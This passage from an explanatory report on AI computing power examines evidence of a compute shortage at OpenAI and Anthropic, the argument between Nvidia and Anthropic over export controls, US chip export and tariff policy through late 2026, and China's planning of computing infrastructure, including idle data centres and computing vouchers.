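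### Evidence of a shortage

Both companies have limited customers' access. In early 2025 Altman delayed the release of GPT-4.5 to some subscribers, saying OpenAI was "out of GPUs", and a month later he limited image generation, saying the GPUs were "melting". Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its heaviest users that summer. A usage cap doesn't prove that chips are unavailable, because a company can limit heavy users who cost more than they pay. Cost is a weaker explanation for delaying a new product for paying subscribers.

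The search for small sites is better evidence of a shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while their giant projects are under construction, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). Each would have less than a three-hundredth of the power of the 10-gigawatt campus. Sites this small don't impress investors and are a nuisance to manage, so the companies would have little reason to seek them if they had enough capacity elsewhere.

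Huang has said that supply can meet only about 70% of demand. Nobody outside Nvidia can easily check this, and talk of a shortage encourages customers to order early. Buyers who expect to receive 70% of what they order may also order more than they want, which makes demand look larger than it is.

OpenAI's prices are mixed evidence of a compute shortage. In July 2026 it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, which seems odd for a company short of compute. In her post, Friar attributed such cuts to efficiency and said OpenAI had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20%. That would cover Terra's cut but not Luna's, so competition from cheap models probably played a part. She announced no cut for Sol, the most capable of the three, and a faster version of it costs twice as much.

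In October 2026 the podcast host John Collison asked Altman why high prices for chips and memory hadn't brought more supply. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman replied (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). He said memory makers remembered nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. His longer-term answer was robots that run chip factories and build power equipment and data centres.

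The memory makers' caution may also mean that they are less sure of future demand than Altman is, and they would own the empty factories if he is wrong. But they earn very high prices while memory is scarce, so they have a reason to expand slowly even if they agree with him.

### Permits and public support

A shortage of compute also gives officials a reason to approve projects. In its infrastructure blueprint for the United States, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction and America had none. It also listed chips and energy among the resources that nations must harness. At an investors' summit in Washington, Altman described a site where 10,000 people from different skilled trades were working, according to Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

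Residents near the sites tend to care more about what a data centre will use. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York*, compared the electricity demand of OpenAI's planned sites with that of New York City and San Diego combined. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, reported that OpenAI offered commitments to local people near a 3.2-gigawatt project in Georgia, hoping to avoid the opposition that other projects had met. In November 2026 the company tried a new name for data centres, which Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, saw as an attempt to win people over. Perry had complained that "compute" makes enormous buildings sound like a natural substance, and the new name applied the word to the buildings themselves.

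The shortage may still be real, and a company that lacks power has good reason to tell officials. But there is much better evidence that more compute would be profitable for OpenAI than that the country needs it, and speeches about cancer and China tend to conflate the two claims.

### Nvidia against Anthropic

Industry leaders agree that compute is valuable but disagree about who should be allowed to buy it. Nvidia and Anthropic have argued about this in public since 2025.

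In spring 2025 Anthropic called for tighter export controls and warned that smugglers had moved chips in fake baby bumps and in shipments of live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the smuggling stories as "tall tales" and said American firms should concentrate on innovation. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and that the rules had given Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. He has also argued that America does better when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

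Amodei argues that chips are the main thing China lacks, so selling them helps an authoritarian rival catch up in a technology with military uses. At Davos in January 2026, after Washington agreed to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, he compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Each company's position fits its business. China provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, about 13% of the total. Anthropic sells no chips, competes with Chinese developers, and buys from the same limited supply of chips that Chinese customers would draw on. It had also given up most of its Chinese business by September 2025, when it stopped serving companies under Chinese control. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists Chinese competition as a risk, along with the possibility that further American rules could shrink its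 market.

Amodei's stance does carry some risk for Anthropic. He has compared Nvidia's sales to nuclear proliferation, and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic can take this risk more easily than most companies because it also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

Both sides have a stake in the argument, so the claims that others can check matter most. Nvidia was wrong to play down smuggling, which Epoch AI's estimates suggest has been large. Huang was right that the controls would push Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, though Huawei's share of the world's AI chips was still small in 2025. Liang's complaint supports Amodei's case, because it comes from a customer who says the embargo hurt. It also supports Huang's case a little, since a developer that badly wants Nvidia's chips and can't get them is the kind of customer Huawei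 needs.

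## How does the United States use its control over compute?

Nvidia and Anthropic are arguing over American policy because Washington can stop an AI chip from reaching China even if a Taiwanese company made it. Under President Biden, the government used that power mainly to deny advanced chips to rivals. Under President Trump, it has kept most of the rules but lets companies sell China some restricted chips if the government gets a share of the proceeds. Both administrations have also tried to bring more chip factories and data centres to the United States.

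### Denying compute to rivals

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the October 2022 controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits and required a licence for chips bound for China that reached both.

The first limit was a speed score of 4,800, which the bureau calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or with 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, so slow links waste much of the chips' speed.

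These limits would have had little effect if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, since TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The bureau therefore extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to foreign chips made with certain American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment was made with such technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American tools or design software, so TSMC needs an American licence to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

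The controls also covered the machines that make chips. Otherwise, the ban would have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market and let them buy the equipment to serve it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers need a licence to equip a Chinese factory that makes processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or later, with similar limits for memory. Americans also need a licence to do work that supports such a factory. McGuire (2025), who helped design the controls, told Congress that restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment were among the most powerful tools it had for competing with China.

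### The 2023 revision

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing the A800 and H800 for China. These chips calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100, but their connections to other chips were slow enough to stay under the rule's limit on link speed. The bureau decided that they could train AI models nearly as well as the originals. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, so their calculating speed alone was enough to restrict them.

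Officials also worried about a second workaround. Export Compliance Daily reported that a buyer could get the same computing power by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Lowering the speed limit from 4,800 to 1,600 would have covered those chips, but CSET explains that it would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued products. The bureau therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Newer chips have a higher density because they fit more computing into the same area. A data-centre chip now needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92.

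The revision also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because officials feared that chips would pass through them to China. For the first time, the controls depended on where a buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located. A French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia would probably get a licence for H100s, while Alibaba's subsidiary there would probably not.

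The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) asked for comments on a gap in the restrictions. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one from an American cloud company. Who owns the chip matters little if the purpose is to limit how much compute Chinese developers can use.

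Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It scores about 2,400, and its density is low enough to avoid the second test, but its memory is faster than the H100's. The controls were based on arithmetic performance, so Nvidia could legally sell China a chip that was poor for training but very good for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed. In December 2024 the bureau restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but the rule didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

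### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that would have sorted every country into one of three tiers.

Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy none. About 120 countries in the middle tier could each buy up to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, that would fill a 70-megawatt data centre, with less than a hundredth of the power capacity of the campus OpenAI leased in 2026.

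The rule offered several ways around the cap. A country could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the US government. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count toward the cap. A trusted local company could apply for a separate allowance that rose to 320,000 chips over two years. Large American cloud companies could build in middle-tier countries without using up those countries' caps if they kept at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

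The designers wanted to stop smuggling through third countries and keep the largest clusters in places the US government trusted. The limits would also have steered much of the world towards renting computing power from American companies. Nvidia and the governments of middle-tier countries, including several European Union and NATO members, objected strongly.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It has since preferred to negotiate with one government at a time, starting with the Gulf states. The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence about whether they would have worked.

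### What denial has done to Chinese capacity

Epoch AI's customs data provide the most useful estimate of the controls' effect. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect from rules that restrict chips by performance. However, the two shares cover somewhat different periods. The gap also reflects the weakness of China's own chips, which the equipment controls partly caused.

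Smuggling has partly offset US export controls. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, according to the middle estimate.

Other figures are weaker evidence of capacity than they seem. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share can rise because Chinese factories make more chips or because China imports fewer. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, says Chinese models' share of global AI use, measured in tokens, rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026. But anyone can download many of these models and run them on American chips, so the figure measures the models' popularity rather than how much compute China has.

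None of these estimates shows what would have happened without controls. Chinese companies would surely have bought more Nvidia chips, but Beijing was promoting domestic chipmaking long before 2022, and nobody knows how much slower that effort would have been.

### Selling compute on terms

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which halted sales. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they had designed for China. The agreement brought in little money because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter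 that ended in October.

Trump went much further in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and scores more than six times as high as the H20.

| Chip | Speed score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | Unrestricted until the 2023 revision |
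| H20 | about 2,400 | Unrestricted until April 2025, licences promised that July |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Not allowed |

The government collects the payment as an import tariff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships them to the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that they don't exceed the permitted performance. The government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive, and Nvidia then exports them to China. Chips for American data centres, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt from the tariff. The licences also limit the volume of exports to half of what Nvidia sells to American customers.

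### The legal objections

The Export Control Reform Act, which underlies the licensing system, forbids the government from charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application. The administration can argue that the tariff rests on a different law and would not apply to a chip made in America and sold to China. But the government announced the payment and the permission together, and the tariff will apply to few if any chips except those going to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees, so the outcome of a legal challenge is hard to predict.

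The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported goods because they burdened exports indirectly. A tariff on goods imported only to be re-exported looks similar, although the government technically collects it on an import.

A third problem concerns the tariff law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The government found that America depended too heavily on foreign chips, but a tariff on chips that only pass through the country does little to reduce that dependence. Supporters answer that the tariff might encourage companies to make chips in America for export, and that courts have usually given presidents some latitude under this law.

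These objections may never reach a judge. A person who sues must show that the arrangement harmed them. The companies paying the tariff have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but they asked only for access to company records.

### Does selling keep China dependent?

The administration argues that Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips will write software for them and keep buying them, while a ban would send those developers and their money to Huawei. In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on designing better chips.

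Opponents of selling AI chips to China say the chips themselves are the scarce resource. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that such sales were "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

The disagreement depends largely on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to China's total. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked customers, American sales would take business from it and might slow its progress. If Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make, each H200 adds to the total. FDD Action says memory, packaging and processor manufacturing limit Chinese output. Because these are supply limits, most imported chips probably add to China's capacity for now. The administration's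 argument could still be right over a longer period, because software habits last for years.

Beijing has also made it harder for Washington to create the dependence that is supposed to justify allowing chip sales to China. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under import licences that China granted case by case, and each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

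### The position in late 2026

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the government had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after the government had approved sales to them.

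Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The approved chips would increase that total by more than 40% if they were all as fast as the H200 and all reached China. But the approval records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

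Congress is now close to taking some of these decisions away from the administration. On 8 December 2026 House Republicans released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three chip measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.
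- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

McGuire said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop sales of several critical tools. He also said the bill would require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the cloud gap left open in 2023 (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

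Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that support for controls grew after Huang testified in early December about chip smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

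A trusted server could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would also have accepted periodic inspections instead. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming could bring smuggled chips back for the inspection.

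### Exporting American AI to allies

The administration also wants to sell compute to friendly countries, and has gone from limiting these exports to promoting them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

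The Diffusion Rule and the export programme both aim to have other countries run their AI on American technology. Biden's officials worried that chips would leak to China or that rivals would build large clusters in countries with weak security, while Trump's officials worry more that a country refused American chips will buy Huawei's. That last danger looks fairly distant for now, because Huawei has plenty of demand at home. A country that buys a bundled package of chips, cloud and models from one American group will find it hard to switch suppliers.

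### Building compute at home

For much of the past decade, the United States combined export controls with subsidies for domestic chipmaking, a policy that PYMNTS describes as now breaking down. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories and a 25% tax credit for building and equipping them. Companies that took grants had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, so the grants also served to limit China's capacity to make advanced chips.

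The largest project for AI chips is TSMC's complex in Arizona. TSMC received $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act grants, about 4% of the $165 billion it planned to invest after raising its commitment in March 2025. The tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025, is worth much more. But TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, before the act passed, so the subsidies can't explain the whole project. The factory made its first Blackwell silicon in October 2025, but the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory was still done in Taiwan, so the complex doesn't yet give the United States a supply of AI chips that could survive the loss of Taiwan.

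Trump has asked for more in return for public money. In August 2025 the government converted grants promised to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company and became one of its largest shareholders.

Stargate is privately funded, but the president offered to help it get electricity and permits. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced the project with Trump at the White House on his second day in office, promising to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running by September 2025. OpenAI has since turned towards leasing, which makes the $500 billion hard to check, because a campus that another company finances and OpenAI rents can count towards the total.

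The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits, more electricity and more trained electricians, as well as stricter enforcement of export controls and more sales to allies. A smaller proposal was a financial market for compute. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to speed up approvals for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land. The Energy Department had picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

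These measures aim to reduce delays, which can be expensive. In the Carnegie model described earlier, opening a 100-megawatt site a year late cost more than a doubling of electricity prices did. But most data centres stand on private land, where local officials decide on zoning and a utility decides when to connect them, so delays often have causes other than federal permits. The administration has since turned to the grid, ordering some old power plants to stay open. In October 2025 the energy secretary also asked federal regulators to speed up connections for very large users, especially those that agree to cut their demand when power is short.

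The best public measure of construction is the Census Bureau's monthly survey, in which project owners report how much work they completed. Spending on factory construction roughly doubled in the two years after the CHIPS Act passed, then began to fall. Chip plants accounted for much of the rise. Spending on data centre buildings rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion by mid-2025. The survey leaves out servers and chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so it greatly understates total spending on data centres.

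The timing suggests that the CHIPS Act had a larger effect than the Action Plan. Factory construction jumped after the subsidies arrived, while data centre spending had already quadrupled before the plan came out. The American share of newly delivered compute was still rising in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the demand described in earlier sections would explain that even without federal support.

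### Where the three uses conflict

H200 sales directly weaken the policy of denial. The 25% tariff also gives the government a financial reason to license sales that its security officials might reject. If the approved chips sold for $30,000 each, the tariff would raise about $6.6 billion, a modest sum equal to TSMC's grants.

If officials will trade away a restriction for magnets or money, allies also have less reason to believe that it was essential to security. That matters because the equipment controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose sales by complying.

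Sales to China can also slow the construction of American data centres. The H200 and Blackwell chips need similar TSMC production lines and the same scarce type of memory, so a chip for Tencent may mean one fewer for a data centre in the United States. The volume limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Exports to allies draw on the same supply, though the US government may reasonably prefer a cluster in a friendly country to one in China.

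Denying technology to China also hurts the building programme, because American equipment makers earn a large share of their revenue in China and use it to develop the tools that new American factories will need. Tariffs on imported chips would encourage domestic manufacturing but make data centres more expensive. For now, the administration has put cheaper data centres first, so its January 2026 tariff exempts chips for data centres in the United States.

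## How does China plan and allocate computing power?

Chinese officials plan computing power as public infrastructure, alongside power grids and water supply, although companies pay for most of it. Unlike the United States, China can't freely buy the best chips, so much of its policy aims to get more out of the hardware already in the country and to replace what it can't import.

### How *suanli* became infrastructure

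In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), whose first sentence describes computing power as "a new productive force". "Productive force" is a Marxist term for whatever drives an economy. The second character of *suanli* (算力), the Chinese word for computing power, also appears in the words for productive force and electric power.

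The plan's glossary defines *suanli* more narrowly, as the ability of data centre servers to process data, measured in operations per second. This is a measure of capacity, like the rating of a power station, so a chip that sits idle all year adds as much to the total as one that runs day and night.

Computing has since become a higher official priority. The infrastructure chapter of the Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* includes "a nationwide integrated computing network" alongside transport, energy and water. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, listed computing power among six networks that the country should strengthen, according to SMM's *CPC Central Committee Meeting Focuses on Economic Work, Infrastructure, and AI+ Initiative* (2026). The others are water, power grids, communications, urban pipelines and logistics.

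Two months later, computing power appeared in a national energy plan for the first time, as Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China’s new-energy plan* reports. Computing's electricity demand should grow by more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year until 2030, equivalent to adding 11 gigawatts of constant demand every year.

The government also wants infrastructure spending to support economic growth. Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) puts expected investment in all six networks at 25 trillion yuan over five years. Computing's share is about 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion), mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

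The 4 trillion yuan averages 800 billion yuan a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts 932 billion yuan of Chinese AI investment in 2026, which would be 15–20% of the American level. The two figures cover somewhat different things, but much of the 4 trillion is probably money companies would have spent anyway.

### East Data, West Computing

China's "East Data, West Computing" programme aims to process data from the east of the country in the west. In February 2022 the government completed the programme's list of eight national computing hubs, which contain ten clusters of data centres. Sixth Tone lists four hubs in poorer inland regions: Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. The other four are around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta, in the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, and around Chengdu and Chongqing.

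The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, said the east was running short of land and energy for data centres, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*. The west has plenty of both. In Inner Mongolia, wind and solar electricity costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool data centres for nearly ten months of the year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

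Distance limits which computing work can move. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 12 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,200 kilometres away and back, and network equipment adds to the delay. The government set a limit of 20 milliseconds between eastern and western hubs, and officials said in 2024 that they had met it, according to TechRadar's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs*. The 2023 action plan set limits of 5 milliseconds between important facilities in the hubs and 1 millisecond within cities.

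| Work | Effect of a 20-millisecond delay | Can it move west? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Negligible if all the chips are in one place | Yes |
| Backups and film rendering | Negligible | Yes |
| Chatbot answers | Small, since the model takes seconds to write | Usually |
| Cloud gaming | Players may notice it | Only with some loss of quality |
| High-frequency trading, fast factory control | Too slow | No |

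The 2023 plan called for small "edge" data centres to handle work that has to run close to its users, such as trading, games and factory systems.

Bandwidth is another limit. A petabyte of data, about a thousand laptop drives' worth, would take 22 hours to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second line at full speed. In April 2026, China Daily still described delay and bandwidth between eastern and western China as unsolved problems.

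Customers were slow to move at first. Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, cleared farmland for an industrial park of data centres more than 1,200 kilometres from the metropolis they were meant to serve. The data centres were two-thirds idle in 2021, according to *Oceans of data lift all boats* by MERICS, a German think tank on China. MERICS judged that the programme "defies market logic" because technology companies want to process data near their customers.

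AI has weakened that objection, since training can happen anywhere. Zhongwei now attracts large technology companies, and Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has done even better. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts Ulanqab's data centres at 12.5 gigawatts, compared with about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. The larger figure includes planned sites, so much of that capacity may never be built. Ulanqab is also close to Beijing, so its success doesn't show that companies will build wherever planners want them to.

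Cheap electricity matters more in China than in the Carnegie model of an American data centre because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. The consultancy Trivium China (2025) explained that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. These systems use more power, which is less of a problem when the government helps pay for it.

### Capacity targets and the national network

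The 2023 action plan set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, suitable for AI. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is the computing power of about 2 million ordinary laptops by the plan's estimate.

According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), China's official total for AI computing was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. That was fifteen times the target. By June 2026, Xinhua was reporting 2,185 EFLOPS.

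A change in how the ministry counts computing power may explain much of the overshoot. Data Center Dynamics noted in 2023 that the ministry didn't disclose its method. Nvidia's A100 can do 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones, so switching from counting 32-bit operations to counting 16-bit ones would multiply the total even if no chips were added.

The newer figure, 1,590 EFLOPS, looks plausible if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic. It would then equal about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply for the same date. But the figure probably can't show whether China met its 2023 target.

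The national network is supposed to make this capacity available wherever customers need it. Planners describe it much as they would a power grid. The five-year plan calls for a platform to monitor and schedule computing power, and for common standards for pooling it and for "grid connection". According to Xinhua, a national service platform is connecting provincial platforms in 31 regions and has more than 10,000 business users and 200 providers.

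Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks American export controls pushed Beijing towards this policy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), she argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip research but can make sure existing chips are used. The plan also encourages companies to use public clouds, which share hardware more efficiently than separate company data centres. About 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud by one state-backed estimate, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

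Computing power is harder to share across a network than electricity. Electricity from any power station can run any machine, but software written for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's. A network also can't easily combine many small data centres into one large one, because a training run needs fast links between its chips. It can send separate jobs to different places, but even that is difficult at present. China Daily reported that the arrangements for scheduling work across regions weren't fully in place.

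### Computing vouchers

Cities also help smaller companies pay for computing. At least 17 had committed to offering "computing vouchers", according to a *Financial Times* count cited in PYMNTS's *China Offers ‘Computing Vouchers’ to Small AI Startups*. The vouchers cover part of the cost of renting AI computing, so the city subsidises the customer rather than building a data centre.

Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan ($68 million) a year in vouchers for renting computing power. The vouchers cover up to 50% of the cost for businesses and institutions, and up to 60% for start-ups, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. In some cities the subsidy reaches 80% (Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*).

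Shanghai chose a lower subsidy rate and a larger budget. In July 2025 it announced 600 million yuan of vouchers for organisations that lease AI computing power, covering up to 30% of the rent (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025)). By March 2026 the budget was 1 billion yuan a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). These sums are the cities' budgets, and actual spending depends on how many companies apply.

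These subsidies pay for little computing power compared with the country's total. At a 50% subsidy, Shenzhen's budget supports 1 billion yuan of rentals. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier, that would rent about 6,000 H100s for a year, or 0.3% of China's total.

Vouchers don't increase the supply of chips. "It won't help with the scarcity of the resources," the analyst Charlie Chai said of the policy, in a *Financial Times* report summarised by OODA Loop. If every good chip is already in use, a subsidy mostly changes who gets to use them and may raise rental prices. Vouchers make more sense where local data centres are idle, because extra customers use capacity that would otherwise be wasted, though this also helps the owners of data centres that cities perhaps should never have approved.

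### Idle data centres

China had more than 500 AI data centres in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu. The 2023 action plan set a target of 50 by 2025. Several estimates suggest that many of the centres are little used, though the estimates measure different things.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in use at the national hubs | 63% | 2024 |
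| Chip-hours used, as a share of those available | 36.8% | 2025 |
| Average use of the chips in AI data centres | under 30% | 2026 |
| Use of computing power on leading platforms | 90–95% | 2026 |

The first figure comes from the National Data Administration, as TechRadar reported. The others appear in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), an article warning of a computing bubble.

The figure of under 30% comes from Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, which would gain if customers left small data centres for large clouds. Zhang multiplied two estimated averages for chips, 60% on a measure of how fast they run and 50% on a measure of how fully they are loaded. The article concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted. This overstates the waste, because even a busy cluster runs well below its rated speed. By Zhang's estimates, about half the capacity is idle.

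The 36.8% utilization rate comes from a state think tank, which counted 3.8 billion available chip-hours and 1.4 billion used. About 430,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion chip-hours, and China has several times that many chips, so the count probably leaves out many of the clusters that the largest companies use.

A JPMorgan report repeated the claim that up to 80% of Chinese data centres are idle. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects that this figure counts ordinary data centres together with those built for AI. The article also says that people in the industry use at least five definitions of utilisation, from whether a rack contains any equipment to whether it earns any money.

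Even so, there is good evidence of waste. One data centre in western China with about a thousand chips costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Fewer than half of its racks contain equipment, and its servers are less than 30% used.

According to Huxiu, local officials still had reason to build because their superiors judged them on investment, number of racks and rated speed, while customers cared about the price and reliability of a chip-hour. Subsidies also attracted investors who knew little about the business. In 2024 there were 458 tenders connected with AI data centres, and one county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

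In its 2023 plan, Beijing already asked for stronger justification of new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was in use. The boom continued, and the planning commission has since tightened approvals for large new sites.

### Why leading developers are still short

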